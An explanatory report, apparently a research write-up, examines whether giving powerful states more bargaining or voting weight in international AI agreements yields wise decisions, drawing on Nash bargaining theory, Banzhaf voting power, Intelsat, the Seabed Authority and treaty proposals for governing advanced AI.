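# Weighting nations by bargaining power in AI governance, and whether it leads to wise decisions

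## What it means to settle an AI agreement by bargaining power

Governments have begun to negotiate over which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems companies may build, what tests must come first, who may buy the best chips and who shares in the gains. Some of these talks take place in the United Nations, where small states have a voice, but much of the influence lies elsewhere. Hopes for any global approach to AI safety depend on the United States and China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open their own dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

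Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes how this imbalance shapes what each government wants from a treaty. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to bind them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would open its companies' models to outsiders. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for their technology, and they put access to it ahead of writing their own rules.

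If a few strong states settle the rules for advanced AI, we have reason to expect good rules only if something in the procedure makes them more likely. This doesn't assume that strong states are wicked or that weak ones are wise.

### The bargaining table and the weighted vote

Bargaining power can shape an agreement informally, when the parties negotiate without counting votes until everyone whose consent matters is satisfied. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards extinction by AI as a serious prospect, would work largely in this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China,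 would govern the ban and could later admit other states with significant power or with leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues write that decision-making power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". The remaining countries would be asked to join an agreement run by two governments. They would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure, and some of those that refused would face economic sanctions.

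Weighted voting formalises bargaining power by giving stronger members more votes. *Lit review of some international organisations* reports that international bodies first decided by unanimity, that technical unions turned to majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and that commodity organisations began to weight votes after the First World War. The founders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank chose weighted voting at the end of the Second World War. By the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries were pushing against the practice.

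Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Votes would be allocated by equity in the project, and the United States would hold 52% of them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The most important decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

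Forethought justifies the 52% on grounds of feasibility, arguing that the United States is already dominant and would not join for less influence. Formal weights usually come from a bargain like this, because the parties have to agree on them before anyone can vote with them.

### Trumpets, pianos and a broken lift

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get favourable terms because it can walk away, threaten, wait or offer what others need. A house seller with three eager buyers has far more of it than one who must move by Friday, even if their houses are equally good.

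Much of the difference lies in what happens if the talks fail. Theorists call this the disagreement point: what each party gets if no deal is reached. In the standard two-person model, as Trockel sets it out in *In What Sense Is the Nash Solution Fair?*, the players either agree on a pair of payoffs or fall back to that point. (John Nash's well-known formula for the outcome takes it as an input.)

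The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite illustrated the idea in 1955 with two neighbours, Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano. Without an agreement, both may play at once. That is worse for Luke, who would prefer silence, than for Matthew, who would rather hear both instruments than neither. Matthew can therefore hold out longer, and Braithwaite's calculation gave him 26 evenings of play to Luke's 17.

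Braithwaite offered this as a fair division, but Rawls (1958) objected in *Justice as Fairness*. If Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether anyone else is playing, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas, the same method lets Matthew drum whenever he likes. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. He objected to inferring what is fair from a prediction about bargaining, not to the mathematics as an account of how amoral egoists might behave. He kept to this view. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later statement in which Rawls requires a fair agreement to eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in a society over time.

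The remaining terms all fit into one small apartment building. Three owners vote by floor area: the ground floor has 51 votes, the first floor 48 and the attic 1. These numbers are their voting weights. The owners also need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences or judgements into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as a function that assigns a decision to every possible combination of votes. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as −1, weighted majority rule adopts a proposal when

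*w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*v*<sub>n</sub> > 0,

where *v*<sub>i</sub> is the vote of member *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that member's weight. With equal weights this is ordinary majority rule. A power-weighted rule, formal or informal, gives more say to parties with more money, technology or force.

The threshold is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. The owners might require more than half to repaint the stairwell and three quarters to sell the garden.

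A person's stake in a decision is how much they stand to gain or lose from it. Suppose the lift breaks and the attic owner uses a wheelchair. She can't leave home unless it is repaired. The ground-floor owner never takes the lift and would notice only the bill. The attic owner has the larger stake but only one vote, and the rule doesn't account for that.

### Why 48 votes can be worth nothing

Under a simple majority, the ground-floor owner's 51 votes decide every question in the building. The first-floor owner holds nearly as many but, like the attic owner, has no influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a dictatorship as a rule under which the decision always matches one fixed person's vote, and a simple majority with these weights meets that definition.

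Voting power, as distinct from voting weight, is how often a member's vote can change the result. A common measure is the Banzhaf index. List every group of members that has enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to such a group if the group would fail without that member. Count these cases for each member, then divide by the total for all members. In the apartment building the results depend heavily on the threshold:

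| Votes needed, out of 100 | Who can pass a proposal | Power of the 51-vote owner | Power of the 48-vote owner | Power of the 1-vote owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Ground floor alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 52 | Ground floor with either neighbour | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 53 | Ground floor with first floor | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | All three together | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The weights don't change from row to row, but as the threshold moves one vote at a time, the attic owner goes from having no power to having as much as a neighbour with 48 times her votes, and then back to having none.

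Real institutions have produced equally odd results. As Petróczy recalls in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), Luxembourg's single vote in the Council of what is now the European Union could not affect any outcome from 1958 to 1972. This was because the other five members all had even numbers of votes and the threshold was 12.

Petróczy also calculated the index for the IMF's Board of Governors, where the United States has 16.49% of the votes. Its share of voting power is 23.26% when half the votes suffice, but only 2.90% at the 85% threshold that the Fund uses for some important issues. At that threshold the United States can still block any proposal by itself, because the other members together hold only 83.51% of the votes. Its share of voting power falls because a proposal needs almost every member's support, which makes many other members critical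 too. The index combines the power to pass a measure with the power to block one, and a government may care far more about one than the other.

### What would make the outcome wise

In this report, a wise outcome is both based on an accurate view of the risks and good for everyone affected, whether or not they had a say.

A judgment about the risks is right if it matches a fact that does not depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel of experts who must judge whether a technology is safe. In an AI negotiation, the fact might be whether operators could still shut down a new system, or whether its safeguards would stop someone from using it to design a pathogen.

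The other standard is total welfare, which ranks options by total gains minus total losses for everyone affected. This standard is contestable. Rawls rejected the idea that larger gains for some can justify losses for others, and required that an inequality benefit every party. But total welfare at least includes people who have no part in the negotiations, and it can be used to compare decision rules.

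A decision can rest on accurate facts and still weigh people's interests badly, or weigh them well and rest on a factual mistake. Suppose a council of rich states correctly forecasts that an AI system will bring its members 100 units of benefit and do 300 units of harm to workers in other countries. The council approves the system, and the world is 200 units worse off. Better forecasts would not have helped the workers. Now suppose an assembly of all states weighs everyone's interests carefully, but approves a system because the delegates wrongly believe that its operators can control it. Adding seats to the assembly would not have helped unless the new delegates knew something that the others had missed.

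The standards affect each other, since anybody who tries to maximise welfare has to rely on some estimate of the risks. A bad estimate will often lead to less total welfare, though a group that misjudges the danger will sometimes be lucky.

The central claim is that decisions weighted by power need not be correct or good for the world. In the formula above, *w*<sub>i</sub> depends on a state's chips, money or armed force, not on how accurately the state judges risk or how much its people stand to gain or lose. If a decision does meet either standard, something other than the weights must explain it. The strong states may also happen to judge well, or their interests may coincide with everybody else's.

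Either may be true in a given case, so it does not follow that power-weighted decisions always miss, or even that they usually do. The broken lift example shows that they can miss, but showing that they usually do would take evidence about how closely power goes together with good judgement and with high stakes. If Scher and colleagues are right that superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster, the two governments on the draft treaty's council could get the most important question right while consulting almost nobody. Forethought concedes that its short list of founding members is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but suggests it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control.

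### Where power over AI comes from

Several assets give a state bargaining power over AI. Computing power is the most obvious, because developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run the leading models. Supplying those chips also gives a state power, and one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Capital matters too, and Chatham House reports that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. If Washington tried to build AGI alone, according to Forethought, American allies could withhold chipmaking machines, forbid their citizens to work on American projects or close their markets to American AI, and some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Many of these threats look far-fetched today, as Forethought grants, but they would look less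 so if governments came to believe that AGI was close. China has already used its control over raw materials, restricting exports of rare earths in response to American tariffs, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, and it is concentrated in the United States. According to October 2026 estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries combined have roughly 18%. An earlier Epoch AI count, which covered large clusters of chips in May 2025, gave the United States about three quarters and China 15%.

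The Chinese figures are less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound, because they cover only verified systems and the country discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty: Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Even a large error in the Chinese figures would leave the United States far ahead.

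Companies, rather than governments, own most of this hardware. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Google alone had about a quarter. States can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out, but private firms increasingly make the most consequential decisions about frontier AI. An American negotiator who relies on the country's lead in computing power therefore relies largely on hardware owned by a few companies, whose interests may differ from those of the government and the public.

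## How bargaining power sets the terms of a deal

A lead in computing power helps a negotiator only if it changes what the other side will accept. In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) worked out how this happens when two rational parties bargain, such as an employer and a union or two nations trading with each other.

### From many possible deals to one

Nash describes each deal the two parties could make by two numbers, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>, the utilities it gives them. Utility measures strength of preference. If a party is indifferent between a certain deal and a coin toss over two others, the certain deal's utility is halfway between theirs. The parties can also agree to draw lots between deals, so any mixture of two feasible deals is feasible too. This makes the set of feasible utility pairs convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set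 stays inside it.

One point matters more than the others: the disagreement point *d* = (*d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>), made up of the two parties' fallbacks. Nash assumes that both parties are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each fully knows the other's preferences. He then requires the outcome to satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the parties never settle on a deal if another would make both better off.
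- Symmetry: if the two positions are interchangeable, both parties gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in different units doesn't change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals that the parties would have turned down become impossible, they still choose the same one.

Only one rule meets all four. Among the deals that leave neither party below its fallback, choose the one that maximises

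(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>).

Each bracketed term is one party's gain over having no deal. The product is small when either gain is small, so the rule avoids deals in which one side takes nearly all the gains.

Nash regarded symmetry as an expression of equal bargaining skill. Theorists who want to allow for unequal skill drop that axiom and give each bracket an exponent:

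(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*a*</sup>(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1 − *a*</sup>,

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. The exponents are the parties' bargaining weights. At *a* = 0.5 the rule picks the same deal as Nash's original.

### Two routes to a 70–30 split

Suppose states A and B must divide 100 units of benefit, and each state's utility equals the number of units it receives. If A gets *x*, B gets 100 − *x*.

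With *d* = (0, 0) and equal weights, the two states maximise *x*(100 − *x*). Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each state gets 50.

Now suppose A can secure 40 units alone, so that *d* = (40, 0). The product becomes (*x* − 40)(100 − *x*). The two factors add up to 60, so their product is largest when each is 30, which gives A 70 units and B 30. In effect, A first gets the 40 units it could secure alone, and the two states split the remaining 60 equally.

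Finally, if both fallbacks are zero again but A has a weight of 0.7 and B has a weight of 0.3, the product *x*<sup>0.7</sup>(100 − *x*)<sup>0.3</sup> is largest where 0.7/*x* = 0.3/(100 − *x*), which again gives A 70 and B 30.

A better fallback and a greater bargaining weight have the same effect here, so an observer who saw only the 70–30 split could not tell which had produced it. If the amount at stake grows, however, A's share shrinks when its advantage comes from a fixed fallback but not when it comes from bargaining weight. If the states had 200 units to divide, the fallback of 40 would give A 120 units, or 60%, while the weight of 0.7 would give it 140, or 70%.

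Unless the weights are explained independently, they only relabel the result. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950) derives the solution from a model of the negotiation as well as from axioms, and later theorists used such models to explain unequal splits. Trockel recounts one by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky in which the parties take turns making offers. When delay does the parties little harm, the result approaches Nash's rule with exponents. Depending on the version of the model, the exponents are equal only if the parties see the same risk of a breakdown or take equally long to respond. Greater patience also raises a party's weight. If offers come in quick succession and A discounts future benefits at 3% a year while B discounts them at 7%, A's weight approaches 0.7.

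Fear that talks will fail also weakens a negotiator. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks collapse. Identical players split the gains evenly, but a more risk-averse player gets less. Nash's rule also gives a more risk-averse player less. If B's utility rises only with the square root of the units it receives, so that B cares more about getting something than about getting a lot, A's share of the 100 units rises from 50 to about 67.

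### When it pays to make failure worse

With equal weights, A's share of the 100 units is

50 + (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)/2.

Only the difference between the fallbacks counts. A can therefore do better by improving its own fallback or by damaging B's, and the formula treats the two as equivalent. Damage can pay even when it would hurt the state that threatens it:

| What happens if the talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | A gets | B gets |
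|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state has anything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A can do well alone | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| A can harm B at no cost | 0 | −40 | 70 | 30 |
| A can harm B at some cost to itself | −10 | −40 | 65 | 35 |

In the last row, A would lose 10 units by carrying out its threat, but having the threat available is still worth 15 units to A, because A never has to carry it out as long as B believes it would.

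Nash's first paper excludes such threats by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. His later theory lets each side choose a threat before bargaining. The economist Amartya Sen points out in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) that any theory of this kind faces a difficulty, because a party whose threat has failed to produce a deal has no obvious reason to carry it out, and the other side may realise this. He adds that threats become more credible when the parties keep dealing with each other, as states do.

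If two governments fail to reach a deal on advanced AI, they may race to build it. A government can improve its position in that race by building data centres, or worsen its rival's by withholding chips or raw materials. Either move also improves its terms in the talks, so governments have a reason to race before they negotiate a limit on racing. If each spends 10 units and the two efforts cancel out, the terms don't change and each is 10 units poorer.

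The more likely a shared catastrophe seems, the less a lead in the race strengthens a government's bargaining position, because the lead is worth nothing if the catastrophe happens. Suppose A would come out of a safe race with 40 units and B with nothing, but a catastrophe would leave both at −100. If both governments put the chance of catastrophe at one half, their fallbacks are −30 and −50. The deal then gives A 60 units and B 40, instead of the 70 and 30 they would get if both thought the race safe.

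That holds only if the governments agree about the danger. Let the true chance of catastrophe be one half in every row below, and let each government know what the other believes:

| Who recognises the danger | A's fallback, as A sees it | B's fallback, as B sees it | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −30 | −50 | 60 | 40 |
| Only B | 40 | −50 | 95 | 5 |
| Only A | −30 | 0 | 35 | 65 |
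| Neither | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

When only one government sees the danger, it is more anxious for a deal, so the other gets much better terms because it underestimates the risk. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that bargaining will lead to wise decisions. The other government also has a reason to sound unworried, whatever it privately believes.

Overconfidence can prevent a deal. If A expects 80 units from a race and B expects 30, no division of 100 units satisfies both, even if both would in fact lose by racing. These numbers are invented, and real governments know much less about each other's beliefs than Nash assumes. But the direction of the effect depends only on the fallbacks, because a government that expects less if talks fail will accept less to reach a deal.

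### What Nash's rule maximises

Nash's solution also maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. This can make it look similar to maximising total welfare, so the source of the weights matters.

The proof is short. Measure each party's gain in units that make it exactly 1 at the solution. The product of the gains is then 1 and their sum is 2. Suppose some other feasible deal had a sum above 2. The parties could agree to a lottery that almost always gave them the original deal and occasionally gave them the other one. With a small enough chance of the second deal, the product of their expected gains would exceed 1, which contradicts the claim that the original deal had the largest product. So no feasible deal has a larger sum in these units. Back in the original units, the solution maximises

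*u*<sub>1</sub>/*g*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub>/*g*<sub>2</sub>,

where *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are the parties' gains at the solution itself. If they have unequal bargaining weights, *a* and 1 − *a* replace the 1s on top of the implied fractions 1/*g*<sub>1</sub> and 1/*g*<sub>2</sub>.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack want to swap possessions but have no money. Under Nash's rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values that Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. Jack gets the ball because the gains are weighted by 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack, which makes each unit for Jack count as much as 2.4 units for Bill.

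The weights can be calculated only once the solution is known, so nobody decided that Jack's happiness matters 2.4 times as much as Bill's. Nash calls the utility scales arbitrary. Trockel credits Lloyd Shapley with showing that, when utilities are suitably rescaled, Nash's solution gives both the largest total and equal gains. Trockel describes the weights as a price system because they give the rate at which one party's utility trades against the other's at the point of agreement.

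A change in the fallbacks can change these weights, though they stay equal in the 100-unit example because every division has the same total. Suppose instead that two states are choosing a package of AI policies, and the feasible utilities fill a quarter-circle with a radius of 100. With both fallbacks at zero, each state gets 70.7, and the weights are equal. Now suppose A's fallback rises but the value of each package to each state stays the same. When A's fallback reaches 35, the solution moves to 80 for A and 60 for B. An official told to count A's utility at four thirds of B's would choose the same package. The total falls from 141.4 to 140, assuming that we can compare the two scales. When A's fallback reaches about 88, the solution is 96 for A and 28 for B, A's utility counts for more than three times B's, and the total drops to 124.

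The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a planner who follows the usual rules for decisions under risk, and respects everyone's preferences about risky prospects, must maximise some weighted sum of individual utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* sets out his argument. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so a planner who based them on the parties' fallbacks would need a separate reason for doing so.

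Scale invariance creates a further gap between Nash's solution and total welfare. Suppose each of the 100 units does ten times as much good in B, a poor country, as in A. Multiplying B's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the best deal where it was, so with zero fallbacks the states still get 50 units each. Total welfare is then 550, against 1,000 if B had received everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar case in which two people want a prize that they can't divide. Nash's rule recommends a fair coin toss, whether the prize is worth a dollar to either winner or ten times as much to one of them. A party's larger stake therefore earns it nothing under the rule. (People outside the talks don't appear in the formula at all.)

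### A good forecast of an unfair deal

Braithwaite brought this problem into moral philosophy with an example of two musicians dividing up the evenings on which each could play. Matthew, the trumpeter, got more evenings than Luke, the pianist, only because he minded a failure to agree less. Their talent and need to practise did not affect the division. Rawls called Matthew's edge a "threat advantage" and noted that it would pass to Luke if their preferences were reversed.

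Rawls thought Braithwaite's mistake was to start from the parties' preferences and relative positions, whatever they are, because no analysis of fairness could follow from them. In Rawls's own account, people settle their principles before they know which disputes those principles will decide. In the later passage that Otsuka quotes, Rawls objected not only to threats but also to "de facto political power, or wealth, or native endowments", a list that would easily include chips and data centres.

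Sen reached a similar view by studying households, where men and women cooperate to support a family and also compete over who gets what. He found it entirely plausible as a prediction that a person who would fare worse if cooperation broke down gets worse terms, but odd as an account of justice. When a stronger partner uses the other's vulnerability to demand more, Sen wrote, the offer may be realistic, but it is "hardly overflowing with anything that can plausibly be called justice."

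He also doubted that the standard model predicts household bargains well, because people negotiate over what they perceive their interests to be. A woman who has learned to place little value on her own well-being will tend to get a worse deal, and so will someone whose contribution others overlook. Similarly, a government that underrates a danger to its own citizens could give up their protection for little in return.

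Some economists do treat Nash's axioms as a standard of fairness that describes how an impartial arbitrator would settle a dispute. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* lists several textbooks that take this view. Scholars disagree about whether Nash shared it. The game theorist Ken Binmore said that people who hold it misunderstand Nash's motives, while Sen thought that Nash did mean his solution as a recommendation. Nash's paper gives some support to both readings, since he wrote of "fair bargains" but also assumed that each party wants as much as it can get.

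Mariotti agrees with Binmore about the axioms but gives a new argument that Nash's solution is fair, based on a modest principle of impartiality. Suppose one deal gives the parties gains of 3 and 8, and another gives them 7 and 2. Swapping the parties' places in the first deal gives them 8 and 3, which is better for both than the second deal. An impartial arbitrator should therefore reject the second deal. In practice, an arbitrator can't tell whether one party's unit of utility equals the other's, so a deal that looks fair may fail this test on the true scales. Mariotti proves that Nash's solution is the only scale-invariant one that never fails the test, whatever the true scales are.

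This supports the rule and answers the charge that product maximisation is only a convenient piece of algebra. It doesn't answer Rawls, though, because Mariotti's arbitrator impartially compares the parties' gains over the disagreement point but ignores how their fallbacks came to be unequal. In the 65–35 deal that A obtained by threatening to harm B, each state gains 75 units over its fallback, so the arbitrator would find nothing wrong with the deal.

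The same problem arises under formulas other than Nash's. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a different solution from different axioms. It gives each party the same proportion of the largest gain it could have hoped for. Applied to the 100 units with fallbacks of 40 and 0, it also gives 70 and 30. Any solution that starts from the fallbacks and shares out the gains will carry inequality between the fallbacks into the final terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if fallbacks reflect the parties' strength in a state of nature, bargaining theory leaves very little room for redistribution.

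The strongest case for respecting fallbacks is practical. No state will sign a deal that leaves it worse off than it expects to be without one, and the economist Robin Hanson defends even lopsided deals. But this practical argument only supports giving each party more than its fallback. With a fallback of 40, A has reason to accept any share above 40, such as 45 or 55. The further 30 units that Nash's rule gives A come from how the parties split the gains. A tough negotiator might still refuse 45, and B might not dare to test whether the refusal is a bluff.

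The same gap appears in Forethought's proposal to give the United States 52% of the votes in a joint AGI project. If the US government would refuse to join with 45%, giving it 52% may be necessary for the project to happen. But the country's lead in AI isn't enough to show whether the government would refuse.

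## The case for giving powerful states more weight

The best argument for giving powerful states more votes is that an AI agreement achieves little if the governments that host the leading developers stay out of it, or join and then ignore it. A state that could act alone has little reason to join a body where others can outvote it. A treaty with equal votes might therefore be fair to its members and still fail to bind the countries whose conduct matters most. This argument doesn't depend on powerful states being wise or deserving.

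Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, gives several examples of how powerful states respond to equal voting. They expected to lose votes in the United Nations General Assembly, so they made sure its resolutions would not be binding. They accepted equal votes in GATT, the postwar trade agreement, because it was mostly a forum for negotiation and was easy to leave. When some GATT members later resisted new commitments, the major trading powers withdrew and founded the World Trade Organization. The other members had to follow to keep the benefits of GATT in their trade with those powers.

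### What Intelsat offered Washington

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the strongest example in favour of weighted voting. Forethought's proposal for a joint AGI project draws heavily on it.

The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite network alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It had a large technological lead. Comsat, the private company Congress had set up for the purpose, raised $200 million from investors and had ordered the first satellite before any other government signed up. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology wasn't good enough.

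The United States still wanted partners, because it hoped to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union by serving developing countries and needed foreign governments to build or allow ground stations. But it kept the negotiations away from the United Nations, partly because it expected developing countries to insist on one vote per state.

The 1964 agreement gave members votes in proportion to their expected use of the system. The negotiators estimated that use from international telephone traffic, plus domestic calls spanning more than 2,000 kilometres. Calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico therefore raised the American share, which came to 61 votes out of 100. Britain had the next largest share, with 8.4.

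Under the founding treaty, which appears in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), members first had to try to agree unanimously. If they failed, they voted:

| Type of decision | Votes needed | Who could supply them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of votes cast | The United States alone |
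| Fourteen important matters, including budgets and satellite launches | The US votes plus 12.5 | The United States with some European support |
| Some of those matters, after 60 days without a decision | The US votes plus 8.5 | The United States with Canada, Australia and Japan |

The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to Europe. Together the three held exactly 8.5 votes, so the Europeans could delay the first satellites but not stop them. No important measure could pass without the United States, because all the other members together had only 39 votes. The treaty also limited later entrants to a combined 17% of the votes, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

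In return, Washington promised to negotiate a permanent agreement that would let every member help set policy. That agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. Major decisions of the new board needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, so the United States could no longer be sure of blocking a measure by itself.

Intelsat shows that weighted votes can make a joint project acceptable to a country that doesn't need one, but the United States might have accepted a smaller share in 1964. Forethought reports that Washington committed to an international system before it had a serious plan for how one would work, and under no real pressure from its partners. The United States also stayed in after 1973 with far fewer votes, although by then it had already secured the type of satellite it wanted, the early decision it cared about most.

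### Why the United States stayed out of the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Each member has one vote, and the United States is not a member. Forethought's overview attributes the US absence to the lack of weighted voting. If that is right, the Authority is the reverse of Intelsat, which weighted votes and had the United States as a member.

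One complaint US officials made in the 1980s was that the International Seabed Authority's voting rules ignored the size of US interests, since the United States was likely to be the largest consumer of seabed minerals and the largest contributor to the Authority's budget. Other governments went a long way to meet this objection in 1994, when they agreed to new rules that gave collective vetoes to the main investors in seabed mining and to the main consumers and producers of the minerals (Bräuninger and König 2000, *Governing Global Commons*). *Mineral Resources of Stateless Space* concludes that the United States had achieved its objective of a limited and predictable regulator.

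The United States signed the 1994 agreement but had not ratified the underlying convention when the International Seabed Authority published its *FAQs for the Media* (2025).

A defender of weighted voting could reply that a veto shared with other large consumers is worth less than a veto of one's own. But American opponents also had objections that extra votes would not have resolved. In *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, Groves (2012) complained that American companies would have to pay fees and royalties for redistribution to developing countries. He also argued that the United States could already mine the seabed under its own laws and its agreements with individual countries. A government that believes it can get the minerals without paying would need a strong reason to join, whatever the terms.

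The example of the Seabed Authority therefore supports the general claim that states with good alternatives may stay out of an institution, but it's weak evidence that voting weights determine whether they join.

### When nobody can enforce the vote

Governments can disobey the organisations they join. There is no world police force to make the United States or China switch off a data centre when a council votes for it, so a rule that either country rejects may go unenforced.

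Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, worked out which voting rules can survive under these conditions. In their model, *N* members face a series of proposals, each of which succeeds only if everyone takes part. Success brings each member a benefit *B*. Taking part costs a supporter *θ*<sub>L</sub>, which is less than *B*, and an opponent *θ*<sub>H</sub>, which is more. If somebody could enforce every decision, the members would do best on average by adopting a proposal whenever the number of supporters reached

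*N*(*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *B*)/(*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *θ*<sub>L</sub>),

rounded up to a whole number.

In one example with two members, the benefit is 1, and the cost is 0.5 for a supporter and 1.2 for an opponent. A supporter therefore gains 0.5 and an opponent loses 0.2. The formula requires one vote in favour, so both should take part even if only one supports it, because together they gain 0.3.

Without an enforcer, the opponent can refuse and save itself 0.2. Whether it does depends on how much it values future cooperation. Suppose each member is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, regardless of the other's position. Cooperation is then worth an average of 0.2 per proposal to each member. If one refusal would end cooperation for good, the opponent will comply as long as it cares at least half as much about each proposal as about the one before. Less patient governments would refuse,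 and they would do better with a rule that they act only when both agree.

Maggi and Morelli prove a general version of this. If members are patient enough, they can sustain the ideal rule, which is usually some form of majority voting. Otherwise, the best rule they can sustain is unanimity. A government also counts as less patient in this model if it may soon lose office or if the organisation rarely makes decisions.

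The model treats all members as alike, so it supports giving every member a veto, not giving strong members extra votes. Suppose instead that one of the two members is stronger and could earn 0.1 per proposal on its own if cooperation ended. By refusing to comply, it would lose only 0.1 per future proposal, so it would comply only if it cared at least two thirds as much about each proposal as about the one before. If it could earn 0.2 on its own, it would not comply however patient it was. A better fallback therefore gets a state better terms under Nash's rule, but also makes it harder to get that state to comply.

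An organisation could respond by giving the strong state a veto over the decisions it would otherwise disobey. But it could also compensate states that lose a vote. Maggi and Morelli find that such payments let majority rule work in more cases, though not when governments care very little about the future. They also find that in some cases members do best with unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority rule for the rest. A decision to halt the training of a powerful AI system would surely count as high-stakes, so the argument for a veto is strongest there.

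Vetoes have their own drawbacks, as Posner and Sykes (2014) discuss in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*. Requiring more states to agree makes decisions harder to reach, but leaves fewer states open to exploitation by a majority. Suppose nine states would each gain 1 unit from a proposal and a tenth would lose 20. A simple majority would pass it, at a net loss of 11. Unanimity would stop it, but would also let the tenth state block a proposal from which it would lose only 1 unit and the others would gain 9 in total. Giving the tenth state extra votes is a compromise, because it makes that state harder to outvote without giving all ten a veto.

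This is a good reason to give more votes to whoever has the most to lose, which may or may not be the most powerful state. Posner and Sykes consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the great powers. (In theory, they argue, quadratic voting could solve it.)

The compliance argument also applies to weaker states. Forethought's overview lists lower compliance as a disadvantage of weighted voting and high compliance as an advantage of unanimity. An AI agreement that needs smaller countries to inspect data centres or control chip exports may fail through non-compliance if their objections are ignored, just as it may if US objections are ignored.

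### Dealism and its critics

Robin Hanson defends a more general view, which he calls dealism, in *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that policy conversations don't have to be about what is morally right, because people want various things and being moral is only one of them. On his view, a good adviser helps people find the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can get more of what they want without somebody else getting less.

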